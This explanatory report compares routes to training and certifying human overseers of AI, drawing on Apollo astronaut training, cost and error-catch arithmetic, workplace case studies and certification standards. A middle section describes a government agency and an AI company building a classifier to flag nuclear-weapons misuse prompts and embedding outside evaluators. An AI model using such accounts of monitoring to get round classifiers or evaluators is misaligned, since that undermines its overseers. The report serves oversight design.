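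Teaching scientists to fly took longer and lost more people. According to Apollo Explorer, NASA invited applications in October 1964 and announced in June 1965 that it had chosen six people from more than a thousand applicants. Two could already fly. The other four went to an Air Force base for 55 weeks of flying training, and one resigned within weeks, citing personal reasons. In 1967, NASA picked 11 more from 923 applicants, none of them a qualified pilot. Their jet training lasted 13 months. Two resigned during it, and two more left in the early 1970s without having flown in space.

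Of the 15 scientists sent to learn to fly, 12 finished and ten eventually went into space. One who dropped out, the chemist John Llewellyn, could not learn to fly a jet, according to *John Llewellyn, NASA Scientist-Astronaut Who Never Flew, Dies at 80*. Another, the astronomer Brian O'Leary, had apparently believed that the group might not have to become pilots. Two other scientists from the period told the National Space Society that they had known they would have to.

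Schmitt finished the training and flew on Apollo 17 as lunar module pilot, the only one of these scientists to reach the Moon. He told Catanzariti, in an interview in *Flight training for Apollo*, that he suspected being a scientist had made it harder to learn to fly on instruments. A pilot has to keep scanning the dials, spending no more than a second or two on each, whereas a scientist stays with one thing until it makes sense. Schmitt was also ten years older than the other students, so his age may have contributed. An engineer used to investigating one fault for a week could face the same adjustment when moving to live oversight, such as clearing a queue of scans.

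The scientists also risked losing the expertise for which NASA had hired them. An outside study group recommended that they spend one day a week, plus a full week each month, on research. According to Apollo Explorer, pilots were sceptical, and only one scientist from the first group, whose university was nearby, tried to keep up a research programme. The pilots could maintain their own expertise because flying was part of an astronaut's job.

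### How far does Apollo apply to AI?

NASA held the two groups to different standards, so the pilots' 12 weeks and the scientists' 55 don't show that teaching pilots is faster. Pilots had to learn only enough geology to observe and collect, while scientists had to become qualified jet pilots. Had NASA wanted pilots who could publish research on lunar rocks, their training might well have taken longer than the scientists'. Donald Slayton, who ran flight crew operations, justified the higher standard for flying by saying that a dead geologist on the Moon would benefit nobody. Astronauts had to be fully trained in the skill they would need instantly in an emergency, while geologists in Houston could help with the science over the radio.

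An employer could apply that distinction to AI oversight by having the more urgently needed expertise in the room and the other available by phone. An overseer with seconds to judge whether a patient is in danger needs medical knowledge on the spot, while one who must isolate a failing system before it affects other hospitals needs technical knowledge.

The Apollo comparison has other limits. NASA selected its astronauts from very large pools of applicants, and Foss and Chidester describe the pilots as already strong in the physical sciences, so an ordinary group of engineers or nurses would probably need longer. Few employers could send ten people on two hundred field trips. The scientists waited a long time for a flight, 15 to 18 years for the second group, but more because of budget cuts than because of how well they flew. Apollo shows that experts can learn a useful part of another field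 in months, but nobody on the Moon was checking a machine's answers, and there is no count of errors caught.

Phinney advised future missions to combine experts in different fields in each crew and give everyone general lectures, rather than teach every astronaut every science.

### What each route costs

An employer can compare the routes by working out what it pays for each trained overseer who is still in the job at some later date, say after three years:

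cost per overseer still in post = (T × k + F) ÷ (p × s)

T is the number of weeks of training, k is the cost of a week of the trainee's time, and F is the course fees. The share of trainees who pass is p, and the share of those who then stay is s. The formula divides by both shares because the employer pays for everyone who starts. If 100 people train and both shares are 0.8, 64 pass and stay.

The inputs below are invented, and k is 4,000 throughout. In the first role, the overseer mainly judges outputs, as a radiologist does. The domain expert takes a 12-week AI course, while the engineer spends two years learning the domain. In the second role, the work is mainly technical, such as tracking faults and changes in performance across many systems. The expert needs 80 weeks of technical training, while the engineer needs 10 weeks to learn how the hospital works.

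| Role | Trainee | T | F | p | s | Cost per overseer still in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging outputs | Domain expert | 12 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | About 91,000 |
| Judging outputs | Engineer | 104 | 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | About 1,038,000 |
| Mainly technical | Domain expert | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | About 516,000 |
| Mainly technical | Engineer | 10 | 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | About 143,000 |

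The two roles differ only in T, and that difference reverses which group costs less. The other inputs matter much less in the first role. If engineers passed and stayed as often as experts, each would still cost about 681,000. At the engineers' original pass and retention rates, free courses would lower the cost only to about 990,000. Taking experts away from work may well cost more per week, but even at 12,000 a week, an expert would cost about 241,000.

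Evidence from Apollo supports the same conclusion. The program lost five of 15 scientists before they flew, which raised the training time per scientist who flew by half. The length of the training had a larger effect, since it was nearly five times as long as the pilots' basic geology course.

When the two routes take about the same time, the pass rate and the share who stay decide which costs less. If both took 20 weeks, an expert would cost about 141,000 and an engineer about 238,000, mostly because more of the engineers fail or leave. A real employer may find these rates reversed, since a technology company could hire away a physician who has learned AI.

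For the first role, AI tutoring would have to cut the engineer's domain training from two years to about four and a half weeks to match the expert. Halving it would still leave a cost of about 543,000. An engineer couldn't learn all of radiology in four and a half weeks, but might learn one narrow judgement of the sort that He and colleagues taught in an afternoon. An employer might therefore save more by defining the job narrowly than by buying a better tutor, provided that somebody else covers the cases outside it.

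The formula measures money rather than speed. Part-time training takes longer, as the pilots' 21 months of geology suggest. A physician who can spare one day a week needs 60 weeks to finish a 12-week full-time course. An engineer studying a year of material full-time would be ready sooner, though at much greater cost. The formula also gives the same result whether a person stays for three years or twenty, and it counts the full cost of training people who fail, although failing them in the second week would be far cheaper.

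Its most serious omission is the quality of the overseer. A route that is cheap because its test is easy will look good in the table but produce overseers who miss errors. Both groups therefore have to pass the same planted-error test before their costs can be compared. An employer who doesn't know T could train five people by each route, test them every few weeks and record when each one reaches the standard. Five is too few to estimate a pass rate, but it should be enough to distinguish a training time of 12 weeks from one of 104.

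## When is a pair of specialists better than one hybrid?

An employer that pairs a domain expert with an engineer doesn't have to compete for scarce hybrids, but it pays two people, and the pair works only if each acts on what the other notices. Nobody seems to have tested a pair against a hybrid on the same AI outputs. The next best option is to calculate how many errors the pair and the hybrid would each catch under stated assumptions, then check those assumptions against how experts and engineers have worked together.

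### Who decides in each arrangement

In joint review, a radiologist and an engineer would both examine the head-CT tool's output. The hospital must decide in advance what happens when they disagree. If either can reject an output, they will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If both must agree to reject it, most errors will get through, because each sees problems the other can't. The EU's rule on face recognition gives either person a veto, since the deployer may act on a match only if both confirm it.

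A hospital can also keep an engineer on call. The radiologist decides about each scan and phones the engineer when something seems wrong with the tool. One engineer can serve many departments this way, but the radiologist needs enough AI literacy to recognise when to phone. The hospital might let the engineer switch the tool off without asking, because the engineer may be the first to learn that scans are not reaching the server.

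Large organisations sometimes put an intermediary between the team that runs an AI system and the managers who act on its output. The managers still make the formal decisions, but they see only what the intermediary passes on.

Outside specialists can also work inside the company that develops the AI. The company normally still decides whether to release a model. The outsiders' influence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish.

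### How many errors would each catch?

Suppose, with invented rates, that a hybrid catches 50 per cent of domain errors, such as a missed bleed, and 50 per cent of technical ones, such as a badly calibrated score. A domain expert catches 70 per cent of domain errors and 20 per cent of technical ones, and an engineer the reverse. If their catches are independent and they act on every one, an error gets past the pair only when both miss it:

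share caught = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76

The pair therefore catches 76 per cent of each kind, 26 percentage points more than the hybrid.

Assuming independence favours the pair, because a subtle error is often hard for everyone to catch. At worst, the engineer and the expert would each notice only those errors in the other's field that the other had already caught, and the pair would catch 70 per cent of each kind. Overlap lowers the catch rate by at most six points here, because neither person was adding much in the other's field.

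Two hybrids would catch 75 per cent of each kind of error if their catches were independent, almost as many as the two specialists. Most of the gain in the example comes from having a second person, whatever that person's training. But two hybrids who took the same course and miss the same errors would catch only 50 per cent, the same as one alone. Specialists are a safer choice when the employer doesn't know how much two people's mistakes will overlap.

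Deference can do far more damage than overlap. Suppose the expert has the last word and acts on only a share g of the errors that the engineer alone has caught. Then

domain errors caught = 0.70 + 0.06g

technical errors caught = 0.20 + 0.56g

Six per cent of domain errors (0.3 × 0.2) and 56 per cent of technical ones (0.8 × 0.7) are caught only by the engineer. If the expert ignores the engineer completely, the pair catches 20 per cent of technical errors. For the pair to beat the hybrid on technical errors, the expert has to act on at least 54 per cent of the engineer's warnings about errors the expert missed. An engineer with the final say could ignore the expert's warnings in the same way.

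People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, a risk that came up in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. If each specialist's catch rate fell from 70 to 50 per cent for one kind of error and from 20 to 10 per cent for the other, the pair would catch 55 per cent of each kind, barely more than the hybrid.

Some errors are visible only to someone with both kinds of knowledge, as with the patient whose brain surgery makes the tool unreliable. Suppose the hybrid catches half of these errors and the specialists, working separately, catch none. The hybrid will then catch more errors overall if this kind makes up more than about a third of the total (1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.76 = 0.34). The engineer can prevent many of the specialists' misses by telling the radiologist beforehand which patients the tool handles badly, so that the radiologist can catch these errors alone.

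A pair in which either person can reject an output also raises more false alarms. If each of these people wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct outputs, the pair will wrongly reject 19 per cent, again assuming independence. The pair is still better than the hybrid at telling right from wrong, with a d′ of about 1.58 against 1.28. But the hybrid is five times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, and the pair only four times as likely. When the AI is more accurate than its overseers, whether replacing its answers with theirs helps or harms depends on that ratio. A pair overseeing such a system would do better to investigate a disputed output than to overwrite it. Requiring both to agree before rejecting an output would cut false alarms to 1 per cent, but the pair would then catch only 14 per cent of errors.

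### What does the second salary buy?

Suppose that the AI makes 100 domain errors and 100 technical errors a year, and that each full-time overseer costs 200,000.

| Arrangement | Domain errors caught | Technical errors caught | Total | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hybrid | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Pair, independent, acts on every catch | 76 | 76 | 152 | 400,000 |
| Pair, greatest possible overlap | 70 | 70 | 140 | 400,000 |
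| Pair, expert ignores half the engineer's lone warnings | 73 | 48 | 121 | 400,000 |
| Pair, expert ignores them all | 70 | 20 | 90 | 400,000 |
| Two hybrids, independent | 75 | 75 | 150 | 400,000 |
| Expert with an engineer one day a week | 73 | 48 | 121 | 240,000 |

At its best, the pair catches 52 more errors than the hybrid for an extra 200,000, or about 3,850 per error. That is cheap if a missed error can kill a patient, but expensive if it means a badly worded letter. If the expert never listens, the pair costs twice as much as the hybrid and catches fewer errors. Hybrids may cost more than specialists because they are scarce. If a hybrid costs 300,000, each extra error caught by the pair at its best costs about 1,900.

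With a part-time engineer, the pair catches 21 more errors than the hybrid for 40,000. That figure is based on the assumption that the cases the expert refers contain half of the errors that only the engineer would catch. If the expert referred a fifth of cases at random, the pair would catch about 102 errors in total. Nearly all the benefit comes from the expert knowing which cases to refer, so an employer who saves money on the engineer should spend some of it on the expert's AI literacy.

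### Access and authority at a fashion company

The arithmetic depends on the engineer being able to get the expert's attention. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a large fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. The developers reported directly to the chief operating officer and had no authority over the employees whose knowledge they needed. The researchers compare two projects, one successful and one failed, in which the same developers used much the same methods.

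In the successful project, ten employees called allocators decided how to distribute about 5,000 products a week to some 180 stores. They worked under one manager, who told them to offer the developers interview times. The allocators described their work in similar ways and shared a complaint about poor sales forecasts, which they often overrode. The developers built a better forecasting model and connected it to the screen the allocators already used. After a trial, the company had given it to all the allocators by early 2022.

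In the other project, the developers tried to improve staff scheduling in the stores. They chose nine of about 180 store managers to interview, but had to contact them through regional and district managers and reached only five. Scheduling was a minor part of these managers' work, and many seemed too busy to talk.

The people the developers did reach disagreed about what a good schedule was. Finance managers wanted to hold down payroll as a share of sales, while district managers wanted staffing to match the number of visitors. Store managers wanted to give their most senior sales staff a full 40 hours, for morale. Facing a deadline, the developers adopted the finance team's goal, largely because that team had been the most involved. A test in twenty stores found no effect on revenue or costs, and the company abandoned the tool in November 2023.

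Two projects at one company can't establish a general rule, and the developers were building tools rather than overseeing them. But the failed project came second, so inexperience doesn't explain it. The failure also shows that the error-catching example assumes everyone agrees on what an error is. A finance manager and a store manager would have rejected different schedules. An engineer paired with either one would have learned that group's view and might have mistaken it for the company's. An employer whose managers disagree like this needs to settle the standard before choosing an expert to apply it.

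Narayanan and colleagues recommend giving developers some formal authority, such as a deadline for experts to answer their meeting requests, or creating a go-between role with some authority over the experts. But experts may have good reasons to hold back. By the end of 2023, the company employed about half as many allocators as before, apparently because the forecasts they had helped improve reduced their work. A domain expert who knew this might be slower to explain to an engineer when to override the AI.

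### When the engineers take over the expert's part

Experts can also drop out of a partnership because the work is tedious. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The three developers knew little about teaching methods, so they turned to consultants at the university's teaching centre.

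The developers wanted a second language model to score the chatbot's answers, using criteria the consultants had helped write. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two consultants, who edited draft criteria and compared the automatic scores with their own judgement. Several consultants found it hard to remember whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. The consultants couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, and their edits stayed small. One asked for a way to test changes live, and others wanted the criteria in advance.

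The team then asked consultants to rate the chatbot's conversations, so that it could compare their ratings with the automatic ones. The consultants had to read each conversation in full, choose the relevant criteria and justify every rating. This proved too tedious, so the developers did the ratings instead, reasoning that after the workshops they had a fair idea of how the consultants would apply the criteria.

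They may have been right, but Szymanski and colleagues report no test of how closely the developers' ratings matched the consultants'. The developers could have checked by having a consultant rate a small random sample of the conversations they had already rated. In the invented example, an engineer who takes over from the expert catches 20 per cent of domain errors, compared with 76 per cent for the pair.

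The study covers only one team, and the lead researcher was on it. It still supports protecting the expert's time, since the developers took over the consultants' task for convenience, not because anyone had shown they could do it. Trust also mattered. The consultants were willing to share their knowledge partly because colleagues at their own university ran the project, and some said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. One worried about giving the system "all my tips and tricks".

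### Intermediaries in the Dutch police

An intermediary who cannot see how an AI works may end up replacing its output with their own judgement. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* reports a 31-month study of Dutch police intelligence officers tasked with translating an algorithm's crime predictions for police managers. The officers first passed on the predictions, then began interpreting them, and later curated them. They could not work out how the algorithm arrived at its results, and eventually they substituted their own judgements.

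Replacing the algorithm's predictions with the officers' own could have made the advice better or worse, depending on who predicted crime more accurately. Either way, it makes the system hard to oversee, because managers who don't know an officer has replaced a prediction cannot judge the algorithm by what happens next. A police force could deal with this by recording the original prediction, the officer's version and the outcome. After enough cases, managers could see whether the officers' changes helped.

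The officers had gained influence beyond their formal role, so a rule about who makes the final decision would not have been enough. Better technical knowledge might have helped, although even the engineers who build such models often can't explain a particular prediction. The engineers can at least tell an intermediary how often similar predictions have been right.

### Could AI take the place of the second person?

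If one person with an AI assistant could do the work of two specialists, the employer would save a salary. Procter & Gamble tested something close to this between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses the work of 791 employees, who spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Evaluators scored the ideas without knowing how anyone had worked.

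| Who did the work | Gain in quality over one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 standard deviations |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and on average a second person added almost nothing once AI was available. However, pairs with AI produced more of the very best work, with about 15 per cent of their solutions ranking in the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone without AI.

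The results are less encouraging for judgement, which is closer to oversight. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Random choice would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The AI groups still ended up with better ideas because all their ideas were better to begin with. That advantage wouldn't help an overseer, whose job is to tell good output from bad.

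*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests several possible reasons, including that AI tends to agree with people where a colleague would object. Participants also may not have used the AI when choosing. The result fits the experiment at IG, where AI helped technologists outline articles but not judge what a finished article needed. If an AI assistant used for oversight is the same model as the system under review, or a closely related one, the two are also likely to make the same mistakes.

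The experiment also gave a hint that one partner often deferred to the other. Without AI, the pairs' proposals tended to be either distinctly technical or distinctly commercial, as if one partner had prevailed. With AI, the proposals were more evenly spread. The shift was moderate, and the researchers inferred one partner's dominance from the finished proposals. Still, many pairs seem to have produced one person's answer, even though the partners had been chosen for their different knowledge and were working on a shared task. A pair of overseers could guard against this by each writing down a verdict before they talk.

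### The nuclear partnership

Secrecy can prevent an employer from training one person in both fields. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether people could misuse Anthropic's models for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The agency could not share some of its specialists' knowledge with Anthropic's engineers, and the company had to protect its users' data.

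Anthropic describes bridging that gap as harder than the technical work. After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. The two sides then repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

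In preliminary tests, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. Almost no real conversations are harmful, so false alarms could outnumber correct flags even if the false-alarm rate were very low. The test was too small to rule that out. If it included 100 harmless prompts, for example, finding no false alarms would still be consistent with an actual rate of up to about 3 per cent.

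The classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This resembles a planted-error test, although Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were.

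NNSA had the final say on whether the labels were right, and Anthropic on how to build the classifier and where to use it, so each side decided what it understood best. This avoids much of the damage that deference does in the invented example. Anthropic has tried to hire a hybrid with a security clearance, but that person still couldn't explain a classified reason to colleagues without clearance, so a list that both sides may read is useful even to a company that has hired a hybrid.

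A dispute between the two organisations could end the partnership, a weakness that a single employee would not have. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology immediately. A hospital that relies on a vendor's engineers takes a similar risk whenever the contract comes up for renewal.

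### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently brought outside evaluators into the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

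OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators mostly share the companies' field, AI, so they add independence more than a second kind of expertise. An outsider may question an assumption that everyone on the company's staff accepts, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would still require a biologist, whoever employs the evaluator.

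The right to publish also gives evaluators some protection against deference. A company may never have to explain why it ignored an engineer's warning, but avoiding an explanation is harder if the warning appears in a public report. This protection is weaker if the company releases the model before the report comes out. The right to publish also does not give evaluators the power to stop a release. The comparison with bank examiners is therefore imperfect, because examiners are backed by a regulator that can order a bank to act.

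Both arrangements were less than two months old in early December 2026, too new for anyone to count the errors they have caught. They could become less useful over time, because people who work among a company's staff for a year may come to share its assumptions. METR also works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could cause it to miss the same problem at both. OpenAI has three other organisations that might notice the problem, if their agreed scopes cover the same areas.

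## How is certification for such a role designed?

Certification is a formal finding by an independent body that a person meets a stated standard of competence. Employers can learn far more from it than from an attendance record, provided that the body has defined the job properly and tests people on it. *Global trends in the certification of persons*, from the US standards institute ANSI, describes ISO/IEC 17024, first published in 2003, as the global benchmark for such bodies. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 text in March 2026. Its rules apply to certification in any occupation, so a body must still work out what an AI overseer should be able to do.

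### Analysing the job

BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17024:2012* (2022), a Bahamian draft that reproduces the 2012 edition, requires a certification body to analyse the job first. The body must identify the tasks, the competence each task needs and any entry requirements, and then confirm that the exam matches them. This requirement probably remains in the third edition, whose main listed changes concern definitions, the use of AI and wording shared with related standards.

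For the head-CT tool, the tasks would include reading scans that the tool has not flagged, noticing that some scans never reached the server, and discounting the output for patients who have had brain surgery. A hospital safety officer who watches alert rates has different tasks and would need a different certificate. SFIA, a framework of digital skills, describes AI assurance as a set of responsibilities spread across engineering, operations and independent oversight, not as one role. An employer would therefore learn very little from a certificate for "AI oversight" in general.

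Certification bodies often analyse a job by surveying the people who do it. ISC2 (2026), a non-profit that certifies cybersecurity professionals, announced in July 2026 that it had begun developing an AI security certification. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 10,000 volunteers contributed through job surveys. Surveys can show how people spend their time, but they are less reliable for AI oversight, because overseers don't know which errors they have missed. A certification body could use incident reports from hospitals or banks to identify some of those errors.

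### Writing the standard and choosing who may enter

The November 2025 final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A standard that meets this definition might require the overseer to reject at least 80 per cent of wrong outputs and no more than 10 per cent of correct ones, on cases typical of the department. "Understands automation bias" does not meet it, because it doesn't specify a result.

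Entry requirements determine how much the exam has to cover. If a certification body admits only licensed radiologists, it can rely on their licences to show that they can read scans, and test only the additional skills needed to work with the AI. This narrows the exam but excludes engineers, even those who might do well. The 2012 edition requires bodies to publish their entry requirements and align them with the competence needed. A body may not require membership of an association, or completion of its own course if an equivalent one exists elsewhere.

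### Building the exam and setting the pass mark

ISO/IEC 17024 allows written, oral, practical or observational exams, so a certification body could use a test in which candidates look for planted errors. Each sitting must be about as hard as the last. The body must also consider the risks of reusing material, which are serious for this kind of test because a candidate who has heard where the errors are will catch all of them.

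Before launch, a certification body can try out the questions on volunteers. A question that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones is probably faulty. ISC2 sought 3,000 people for a pilot in December 2026. Its chief operating officer said the pilot would help show whether the exam measures competence reliably and fairly.

The 2012 edition requires valid pass and fail decisions, but its clause on exams does not prescribe how to set the mark. A common way is the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. Members of an expert panel imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The average of the estimates becomes the pass mark. Suppose the panel judges three questions at 60, 80 and 70 per cent:

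(60 + 80 + 70) ÷ 3 = 70 per cent

On average, the barely competent candidate would get 2.1 of the three questions right. Scores are whole numbers, so a pass mark of 2.1 requires three correct answers, which this candidate would manage only about a third of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.34). More questions make the result fairer. With 90 questions in the same mix of difficulty, the pass mark would be 63. Someone able to answer 75 per cent of such questions would pass about nine times in ten, and someone able to answer 65 per cent would pass about one time in five.

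The Angoff method ties the pass mark to what the panel expects of people in the job. That seems reasonable for a knowledge exam but could be dangerous for a planted-error test. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study caught 44 per cent of planted errors, so a realistic panel might set the mark near there. A hospital should instead base the mark on the harm it can accept. If the tool makes 100 serious errors a year and the hospital can tolerate 20 getting through, its overseers have to catch 80 per cent, even if the average radiologist catches fewer. If hardly anyone can do that, the hospital needs a second reader or a better tool, not a lower pass mark.

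### Trainers, examiners, appeals and withdrawal

Trainers look bad when their trainees fail, so ISO/IEC 17024 limits their role in the exam. Under the 2012 edition, trainers normally had to wait two years before examining someone they had taught. The final draft of the new edition drops the fixed period and instead bars trainers from examining or invigilating their own trainees unless the certification body can show how it controls the conflict of interest. The 2012 edition also bars anyone who trained or examined a candidate from deciding whether to certify that person.

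Selling courses and exams together creates a similar conflict. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology, sells both. It offers candidates for its AI risk exam a review course, a manual and more than 200 practice questions, according to *AI is reshaping the risk environment. Help lead the way*. ISO/IEC does not forbid this combination, but treats it as a threat to impartiality that the certification body must document and control. ISACA does not list its own courses among the requirements for the certificate.

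AI oversight adds another interested party, the vendor. The company that built the head-CT tool may know its failures best and could supply realistic errors for a test, but it has a reason to choose ones that radiologists catch easily. Taking at least some of the errors from hospitals' own records would be safer.

Candidates can ask the certifying body to reconsider any decision about their certification. In a planted-error test, the most likely complaint is that the supposed error wasn't an error. The body can answer this if later evidence has established the correct answer for each case, as it had for the lung scans in He and colleagues' experiments. Without such evidence, the body should have several experts judge each case beforehand and leave out any case they disagree on.

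Every scheme must also state when the certification body will suspend or withdraw a certificate. The 2012 edition requires certified people to report without delay anything that could affect their ability to meet the requirements. ISACA can revoke its AI risk certificate for cheating in the exam. An oversight scheme might also suspend or withdraw a certificate when the holder fails a spot check at work, because a spot check would be better evidence of current competence than a clean disciplinary record.

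The third edition's new rules on AI apply to certification bodies. According to the final draft, a body that uses AI in any part of the process, such as marking, must provide human oversight and make sure its staff are competent to do it. An oversight certificate is meant to give employers the same assurance about their own staff.

### What the existing credentials test

ISACA builds its AI credentials on earlier professional qualifications. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates for the AI audit certificate must hold either CISA, ISACA's qualification for information systems auditors, or a listed audit or accounting qualification combined with a role in IT audit or advice. They must also accept a code of ethics and complete ten hours of AI education a year. Holders must renew the certificate every three years but don't have to take another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's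 *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

The other ISACA credentials follow the same pattern. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* explains that security managers can take the AI security exam if they hold CISM or CISSP, two established security qualifications. For the AI risk credential, ISACA accepts any of 27 designations, most of them in accounting, audit, security or risk. Two come from the American Bankers Association, so a bank's risk or compliance manager who holds one can enter directly. A physician or an army officer can enter only if they also hold one of the listed designations.

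In October 2026, ISACA had a fourth credential, in AI governance, in beta and planned to launch it in early 2027. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, called it an umbrella for the work of security, audit and risk staff (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*).

The IAPP took a more open approach. It launched its certificate for AI governance professionals in 2024 without requiring an earlier qualification, so lawyers, engineers and newcomers could all take the exam. It issued its skills framework in September 2026. Bracy's *What makes an AI governance professional* describes Ashley Casovan, who leads the IAPP's AI governance centre, drafting the framework while the centre was already supporting training and certification. A body that followed the steps above would normally define the skills before examining people on them.

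ISC2's planned exam falls between the two approaches. Candidates need either four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity, or one of six existing ISC2 credentials. If the December pilot succeeds, the exam could open in the first quarter of 2027, six to nine months after ISC2 announced the work.

| Credential | What the exam covers | Who can enter | Adds AI to an earlier qualification? |
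|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, AI audit | Governance and risk, AI operations, audit techniques | Qualified auditors and some accountants | Yes |
| ISACA, AI security | Governance, risk, technologies and controls | Holders of CISM or CISSP | Yes |
| ISACA, AI risk | Managing AI risk across an organisation | Holders of any of 27 designations | Yes |
| IAPP, AI governance | Governing AI systems | Anyone, at launch in 2024 | No |
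| ISC2, AI security (early 2027) | Six areas, from AI concepts to threats and testing | People with four years' experience, or one of six ISC2 credentials | Optional |

These exams cover the AI and governance side of oversight, and little of it concerns checking outputs. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 46 per cent of the 90 questions on the audit exam concern AI operations. Supervising the outputs, impacts and decisions of AI systems is one of seven topics in that part, and would account for about six questions if ISACA divided them equally among the topics. The page also lists 23 tasks, 21 of which begin with "evaluate", and most of these concern an organisation's policies, programmes and controls.

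An auditor who passes the exam should be able to tell whether a hospital has a procedure for scans that never reach the server. This skill is useful for monitoring and for assessment before release. Passing does not show that the auditor, or anyone else at the hospital, would notice a missed bleed. A medical body could copy ISACA's structure by requiring a radiology licence and then adding an AI exam, but it would have to write different questions.

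### Britain's plan for a profession

In its 2025 roadmap for a recognised AI assurance profession, the UK government found that certificates in the field already existed but their quality was hard to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers. The government considered certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two.

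Under the plan, a consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that assurance firms need from their clients. It would then work towards certification or a professional register, probably starting with AI auditors, whose field is the most mature. The government cites the UK Cyber Security Council as an example because the council set a general standard of competence and then defined specialisms within it.

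The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by techUK, the technology trade association that runs the industry advisory group, confirms that a certification scheme would come after this first year's work.

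By late September, work was under way on the code, the framework and the information map. techUK's *One year on* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework, unclear career paths and the absence of a professional body among the sector's problems. techUK is a partner in the project, so it has little reason to understate the project's progress. If the consortium uses its full year, the framework will be ready around June 2027, six months before the EU's first oversight duties begin. Employers are unlikely to have a certificate they can rely on by then.

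The profession would also cover only part of human oversight, because it is for people who assess AI systems on behalf of others. A certified auditor might examine the hospital's tool once a year, but the scheme would not cover the radiologist who uses it every day.

### Do certificates predict performance?

The AI credentials are too new for anyone to know whether their holders do the job better. Software testing is a useful comparison because testers, like overseers, look for faults in something that mostly works. By May 2026, the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), founded in 2002, had given more than 1.5 million exams and issued over 1.2 million certificates (Gəruslu, Keleş and Değirmenci, 2026, *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens*). On those figures, roughly four exams in five led to a certificate.

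Gəruslu and colleagues used ChatGPT, with human checks, to collect practitioners' opinions of the software testing certificates from academic papers and online writing. They then asked four independent experts whether the praise was accurate and the criticism fair. Practitioners valued the certificates for helping their careers and giving testers a shared vocabulary. Critics found the content too theoretical, too reliant on memorisation and weak on real testing skills. The experts found much of the praise accurate and traced several criticisms to wider disagreements about how to test software.

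None of this measures whether certified testers find more faults, and there seems to be no published study that does. That is surprising after 24 years, since the experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could hide known faults in a program and give it to certified and uncertified testers with the same experience. If the certified group did better, that might only mean that keener testers take the exam. Researchers could address this by testing the same people before and after they studied for the exam, alongside a group that did not study.

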